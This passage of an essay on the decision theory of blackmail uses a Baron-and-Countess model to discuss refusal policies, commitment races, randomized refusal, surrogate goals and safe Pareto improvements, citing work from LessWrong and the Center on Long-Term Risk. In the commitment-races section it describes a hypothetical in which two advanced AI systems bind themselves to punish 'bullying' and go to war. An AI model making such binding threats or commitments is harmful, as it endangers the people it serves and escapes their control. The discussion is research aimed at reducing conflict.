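Now suppose that only the Baron can get the sandal made, at a cost of 20. The Countess is glad to have him as a seller, but she wants him to believe that she won't pay much. If he expects her to accept any price below 100, he can ask for 99, which leaves her a gain of 1. If he expects her to refuse anything above 60, he can ask for 60, which gains them 40 each. When he misjudges her and asks for 99, she gives up only 1 by refusing. Refusing anything above 60 therefore does better on average if he foresees it more than 2.5% of the time, whereas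 for refusing his blackmail to do better, he must predict her correctly about 91% of the time.

A single proposal can therefore contain both something the Countess wants to encourage and something she wants to deter. She should welcome the offer of the sandal but resist the price. The Baron can adopt a similar policy of refusing anything below 90. If neither gives way, they lose a sale worth 80 between them.

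One could try to separate blackmail from hard bargaining by motive. Some readers of Yudkowsky's fiction take him to define a threat as something a person does because someone else would dislike it. By this definition, building a road through a man's house because that is the shortest route isn't a threat, but it is one if the builders chose that route because he would mind. Another reader raised the ultimatum game as an objection. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Yudkowsky recommends sometimes rejecting unfair divisions, and the only reason to reject one is that the proposer will dislike it. The reader asked why this wasn't a threat, and nobody in the discussion had a convincing answer.

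### Threats disguised as warnings

Motive also matters because someone who would do the harmful thing anyway can call the announcement a warning. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick, describes his example of an employer who announces that he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open and has resolved to close only to influence the vote, he is threatening them. If he would prefer to close, Nozick thinks he is only warning them, even if he hopes the announcement will change their votes.

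A blackmailer can try to make a threat pass for a warning by first arranging for the harm to happen unless the victim acts. In one of Katz's examples, Mildred wants to keep a rival actress, Abigail, away from an audition. She posts a letter to Abigail's husband about Abigail's affairs, then phones Abigail to say that it will arrive during the audition. Abigail stays at home to intercept it. Mildred is only reporting a fact when she calls, since the letter is already in the post. But she would have had no reason to send it if she had expected Abigail to go to the audition regardless. A policy of ignoring such calls would therefore have protected Abigail, provided that Mildred could predict she would follow it.

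The blackmailer can also change what he wants. Suppose the Baron could train himself to enjoy scandal so much that exposing the Countess would be worth 5 to him, even after his own disgrace. He would then prefer to expose her unless she paid him more than 5, so he could ask for 10 and truthfully say that he was doing her a favour. If the Countess considers only what he would do now if he expected a refusal, she will conclude that he would expose her. She will pay him because she can't distinguish him from the man who enjoys blowing up cars.

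The reader who proposed the test, which asks what the other party would do if the Countess didn't respond to incentives, noticed this problem and suggested a reply. The Countess can ask why the Baron acquired his taste for scandal. He changed himself to commit himself, as he might have done by giving a sealed letter to a lawyer. By his earlier preferences, the change was worth making only if she was likely enough to pay. If he had expected her to refuse, he would not have changed. She should therefore apply the test to the Baron as he was before the change.

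To do this she has to know his history, and a blackmailer has an incentive to claim that he has always loved scandal. Suppose she can't tell which Barons always loved it and which came to love it because they foresaw that she would pay. If she pays, she loses 10 to each of them. If she refuses, the second group never changes, but she loses 100 to each Baron in the first. Refusing is better only if the Barons who would change themselves to exploit her outnumber the others by more than nine to one.

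Payment can cause threats even when nobody has changed their preferences or planned a threat. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a photographer who sells compromising pictures back to the couples in them. If he caught a couple by accident while photographing something else, the fee might seem a fair price for giving up the picture. But suppose that photographers can make a living only near places where lovers meet, and the others change jobs. Those who remain may have chosen their spots for the light, but they are still in business because couples pay.

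If every couple refused, there would be fewer such photographers. But a photographer who doesn't know whom he has caught until he develops the film can't consider one couple's policy when he takes the picture. If he would publish a picture that nobody bought, the couple does better by paying him, even though couples would do better overall if they all refused.

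## Blackmailers whom refusal does not deter

A victim's refusal can't deter a photographer who publishes any picture he fails to sell. It also can't deter a blackmailer who is too foolish to predict it, too spiteful to care about the money, or under orders to threaten everyone on a list.

Suppose that a share *f* of blackmailers threaten the Countess whatever she would do, while the rest predict her perfectly and threaten her only if she would pay. If she would refuse, only the share *f* threaten her, so by the general threshold for choosing a policy, she should refuse if *f* is below *c*/*d*, which is 10% here. If *f* is 5%, she loses 5 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, but if *f* is 20%, she loses 20 by refusing. The threshold is lower if the other blackmailers make mistakes, and falls to about 4.8% if their predictions are 95% accurate.

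If the predictors are perfect, a Countess who would refuse knows that any threat she receives comes from someone she couldn't have deterred. But if she would pay such a blackmailer because refusing will achieve nothing, the predictors would foresee this and threaten her too.

She can do better if she has some other way to recognise blackmailers whom refusal does not deter. A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* suggested giving in only to blackmailers who would threaten even a committed refuser, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. If *f* is 5% and she never mistakes one kind of blackmailer for the other, she loses only 0.5 on average under this policy.

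### Threats carried out for an audience

A blackmailer may threaten a victim he knows will refuse, because other people are watching. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the examples of mafia members and school bullies, who can gain status by carrying out their threats. The essay's tentative guess is that a reputation for this usually does the threatener more harm than good.

Armstrong's *Blackmail, continued* describes how someone who refuses a threat can be punished as an example to others. In his account, American prosecutors threaten people with enormous sentences so that they will plead guilty to a lesser charge and spare the state a trial. To keep the threat believable, prosecutors must occasionally impose the enormous sentence on someone who rejects the deal. A defendant who announces that he will never accept such a deal may therefore make them more likely to choose him.

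Armstrong imagines 10 people who follow UDT among 1,000 who follow CDT. With the Baron's payoffs, a blackmailer who threatens them all gains 10,000 from the payers and loses 1,000 by ruining the refusers. He would rather spare the refusers, but if more than 100 payers then refused too, hoping to be spared, he would lose more than he would by ruining the ten. A refuser can therefore be ruined even when the blackmailer perfectly predicts her choice. Armstrong concludes that a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in.

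One reader replied that the refusers would be safe if they could prove that they would refuse. Armstrong answered that the blackmailer would also have to convince the payers that he could tell the two groups apart, or the payers would try to pass for refusers. So whether refusing protects someone depends partly on what third parties believe.

Another reader doubted that prosecutors calculate, and compared them to a short computer program that threatens everybody and punishes whoever doesn't plead guilty. Someone else objected that prosecutors make threats because threats work, and would stop if they didn't. That is plausible, but ten refusers in a thousand are too few to make the threats fail. In Armstrong's group of 1,010, a blackmailer with the Baron's payoffs would give up only if at least 92 people refused. The payers would save 10,000 between them if 82 of them also refused, but nobody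 wants to be one of the 82 if the plan fails. A reader suggested that the group should reward whoever would lose least by refusing, which would spread the loss.

### Pretending to be a boulder

If victims pay blackmailers they can't deter, other blackmailers have a reason to seem undeterred, or to become so. Readers discussed this problem at length in response to Mikhail Samin's LessWrong post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. One reader observed that a driver swerves to avoid a boulder rolling towards her, or an animal too stupid to predict what she will do. A person who wants her to swerve therefore has an incentive to look like a boulder, or to avoid thinking about how she will respond.

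The Baron could dismiss his spies, burn his notes on the Countess and send the same threat to every rich household in the county. He could also send it with a servant who has no authority to change the terms. One reader compared this to companies whose customer service staff must reject complaints without passing them to a manager. Another reader replied that if someone sends the boulder and collects the money, the victim should consider the sender's incentives. Samin likewise thinks that followers of theories such as FDT would swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that exists because somebody expected them to swerve.

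The share *f* should therefore include only blackmailers who would still make threats if everyone refused. A Baron who stops forecasting how individual victims will respond, because he expects people to pay, is still relying on a forecast about people in general. But that forecast depends on what most victims do, so the Countess's own policy may have had almost no influence on him.

### Does it matter who commits first?

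A Baron who threatens the whole county has already decided what he will do, regardless of what the Countess chooses. One reader of *The Blackmail Equation* thought it was then too late for her to do the same to him, and summed up the point as "who precommits first wins".

Nesov replied that no commitment comes first. What an agent would do if threatened is a fact about its decision procedure, whether or not anyone has announced it. To him, "making a commitment" means showing other people that this fact holds. His opponent objected that people change their strategies. Someone might be considering a strategy at 10:00, adopt it at 10:30, and act on it at 11:00. Nesov accepted this, but said that adopting the strategy doesn't change what was going to happen at 11:00.

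By the end they disagreed less than it had seemed. Both thought that someone who would refuse without ever having resolved to is as well protected as someone who committed in time. Someone who commits too late is protected only against future threats. The opponent then restated the original claim that one side wins if it can make the other learn of its commitment before the other has committed.

On Nesov's view, the Countess doesn't need to have signed anything before the Baron wrote to her. But the Baron's strategy doesn't depend on timing either, and he can be someone who threatens people regardless of how they would respond. The table gives the Baron's utility first and the Countess's second.

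| | Countess refuses whatever the Baron is like | Countess pays only a Baron whom refusal wouldn't deter |
|---|---|---|
| Baron threatens only if she would pay | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Baron threatens whatever she would do | −100, −100 | 10, −10 |

If the Baron knows that the Countess will always refuse, he leaves her alone. If she knows that he will always threaten her, she does better to pay. Each wants to be inflexible and have the other adapt. A reader of Samin's post, apparently from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, used this symmetry to question whether UDT prevents threats. Any reason for victims to ignore what blackmailers do is also a reason for blackmailers to ignore what victims do. The reader thought that something such as cooperation among victims might break the symmetry, but that other factors might favour the blackmailers.

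Always refusing helps the Countess only if it influences which kind of Baron she faces, because against any given Baron she does at least as well by paying only if he is undeterred by refusal. But the Baron can gain 10 by being undeterred even if this doesn't influence her policy, as long as she was already willing to pay undeterred blackmailers.

### Commitment races

The worst outcome in the table occurs when each side commits before learning what the other has done. Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents who care only about consequences have a reason to commit as early as possible. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Concern for their reputation can make them less likely to do either. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one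 who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

Suppose that on the same day, the Baron can irrevocably instruct his lawyer to expose the Countess unless she pays, and the Countess can hand control of her money to a trustee who will never pay a blackmailer. If either of them waits, the other will commit first, and each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed. By committing now, the Baron expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and by waiting he expects 0. The Countess expects −5 by committing now and −10 by waiting. They both commit before either learns that the other has, and the lawyer exposes the Countess.

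Kokotajlo points out that who commits "first" here depends only on what each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on the date. If the Countess can predict that the Baron will bind himself tomorrow, she may feel the same pressure to pay as if he had done it yesterday. She then has a reason not to think too hard about him before making her own commitment.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents can make dangerous commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to see the danger. In his example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for dividing the gains from an agreement. When the systems meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they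 go to war even though neither set out to blackmail anyone.

In a research agenda published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk explains why a commitment may not be safer if it lapses when the other side has made an incompatible one. If two parties each demand 60% of a resource, and one is known to back down in a clash, the other can exploit this by holding firm. Each therefore has a reason to make its demand unconditional.

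Kokotajlo wasn't sure how serious the problem was when he wrote the post, but a year later he called it one of the most important things to think about. People can rarely bind themselves as firmly as his argument requires. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and imagines how badly this could have gone if she had been able to commit to it. He had once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding.

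### Refusing some of the time

A victim who always refuses suffers the full harm from every blackmailer she fails to deter. Samin recommends giving in at random instead, with a probability just low enough that a blackmailer can't expect to gain by threatening her. He takes the method from Yudkowsky's story *planecrash*, in which children learn to use it in the ultimatum game.

Suppose two people have $10 to divide and an even split is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the other player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer half. She rejects offers more often the further they are from fair, so if he offers only $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. She still gets about $3.33 on average from an offer of $4, whereas someone who rejected every unfair offer would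 get nothing from it.

Samin applies the same method to Chicken. If both drivers go straight, each gets −100. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, they get 0. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give them 2 each on average, and Samin treats this as the fair result. If one of them commits to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability of 0.97. The aggressor then gets

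$$0.97 \times 5 - 0.03 \times 100 = 1.85,$$

which is less than the fair 2. The driver who follows this rule gets about −4 on average. That is worse than the −1 for always swerving, but far better than −100.

Any chance of refusal above 1/11 deters the Baron, so the Countess can pay him with any probability below 0.909. More generally, if a blackmailer gains *g* from a payment and loses *s* by carrying out the threat, she must keep the probability of paying below *s*/(*g* + *s*) to deter him. If the Baron lost only 1 by exposing her, that limit would be 0.091, and she would have to refuse more than 90% of the time.

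| What exposure costs the Baron | Deterred if she pays with a probability below | Her average loss if he threatens her anyway | Better than always paying if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.909 | about 18 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 55 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.091 | about 92 | 0.11 |

The last two columns show her results when she pays almost as often as she can without encouraging threats. The last column assumes that the share *f* threaten her regardless and that the rest know how often she pays. If a blackmailer would lose 100 by exposing her, partial refusal is better than always paying even when half of all blackmailers are undeterred. Always refusing is better than always paying only when fewer than a tenth are undeterred. But partial refusal gives her little extra protection against someone who would lose little by ruining her. If he would lose nothing, only certain refusal makes the threat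 pointless.

To choose the right probability of paying, the Countess needs to know the Baron's payoffs. Suppose she pays 90% of the time because she thinks exposure would cost him 100, when it would really cost him 50. He then gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average by threatening her. Samin advises a victim who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs to refuse. A victim who knows a little should pay only as often as she can while being sure that threats are unprofitable.

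The method also works only if the Baron believes that the Countess will draw lots and obey the result. If she draws in private, she can ignore a result that requires her to refuse, and if he expects her to do so, he will treat her as someone who always pays. One time in ten, she would have to accept ruin when she could still buy his silence. Anyone who thinks it irrational to refuse after a threat has been made will think it irrational in that case too, so drawing lots makes the sacrifice less frequent but does not justify it.

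The draw must also be final. One of Samin's readers noticed that a proposer could make a very unfair offer, then a slightly better one each time the other player rejected it. Similarly, if the Baron can ask the Countess twice before exposing her, and she makes a fresh draw each time, she pays with probability 0.99 and he gains 8.9 on average. But refusing to consider any later proposal could make people miss good bargains, because the other party sometimes has an honest reason to improve an offer. The readers found no rule that avoided both problems.

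### Making a carried-out threat less harmful

Other researchers have looked for ways to make a threat less harmful when deterrence fails. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the first such method in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent called Alice who fears that someone will threaten to kill her. She adds a surrogate goal to her existing goals, so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she stays alive.

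The Countess probably can't teach herself to dread platinum, but she could hand her affairs to a steward and tell him to treat a threat by the Baron to burn his own banknotes as he would treat a threat to expose her. Suppose the steward pays 95% of the time in either case, and burning the notes would cost the Baron 99, slightly less than exposure. The Baron now prefers to threaten to burn the notes. His average gain rises from 4.5 to 4.55, while the Countess's average loss falls from 14.5 to 9.5, because she loses nothing when he burns the notes.

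The steward has to give in equally often to both kinds of threat. If he ignored threats to burn money because they are harmless, the Baron would go back to threatening exposure. The Baron must also be able to verify the instructions. And the new goal should affect only how the steward responds to threats, since a steward who tried to stop people burning money everywhere would neglect his other duties.

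Baumann also argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If the Baron only had to burn a few small notes, he would threaten people more often. If the arrangement left blackmailers worse off, they might punish people for adopting it by harming something those people really care about. This balance is hard to get right because victims often don't know how much a blackmailer would lose by carrying out a threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) develops a model in which only the threatener knows what he would lose by carrying out each threat, for example in reputation.

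Baumann suggests that a UDT agent wouldn't need to change its goals. If the best policy were to respond to threats about platinum spheres as if it cared about them, it would do so. Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, had objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to remove that goal or protect it with another surrogate. Baumann thinks other agents might solve this problem by committing not to change their goals again.

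*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents built on language models could follow such instructions. In its example, someone threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business, and the surrogate threat is to burn $100 instead. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios and compared the agents' responses to the two kinds of threat. Simply explaining the surrogate goal to a model worked much less well than training it on examples. A three-step method worked about as well as training and had the fewest side effects. The model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and then answered the translation without seeing the original.

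A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this is guaranteed no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so nobody has to predict who would have given in. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) illustrate the idea with two countries that both claim an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or let the other country have it.

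| | Other country demands | Other country yields |
|---|---|---|
| Country demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Country yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By default, the countries back their claims with armies, so they fight if both demand the desert. They could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to value both demanding the desert at −3, as if it still meant war. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, but if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

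To show that this is safe, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives ignore options that are worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other giving matching ones, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

Unlike Samin's drivers, players using a safe Pareto improvement don't have to agree on what is fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin. They instead have the players write down "dare" or "swerve" after committing to what they will do for each pair of choices. In one of their examples, each player loses 9 in a crash but only 2 on average if both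 write "dare", partly because the players have committed to paying each other. Every other pair of choices leaves both players at least as well off as in the original game, so they benefit even if they disagree about who would have swerved.

Both sides might still reject such an arrangement. The Countess may worry that the Baron will demand more if he has less to fear from a failed threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that each party could make the same demands it would have made if the other had not taken part. The parties may also have to bargain over which safe improvement to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies computer programs that bargain as usual but switch to an outcome better for everyone if they would otherwise clash. Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each prefers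 to use such a program. The Center is still investigating whether those assumptions hold when one party commits before the other.

Oesterheld has identified another gap in the argument, which is that even if an arrangement is certain to improve on the parties' default behaviour, some other commitment might be better still for one of them. The Countess could have told her steward never to pay. Against a Baron who always predicts correctly, she would then lose nothing, whereas a steward with a surrogate goal still hands over 10 most of the time. The surrogate goal is more useful against a Baron who would threaten her even if her steward would never pay, provided that he only wants her money. If he wants to frighten her neighbours into paying, burning his own banknotes won't help him unless they have given their stewards the same surrogate goal.
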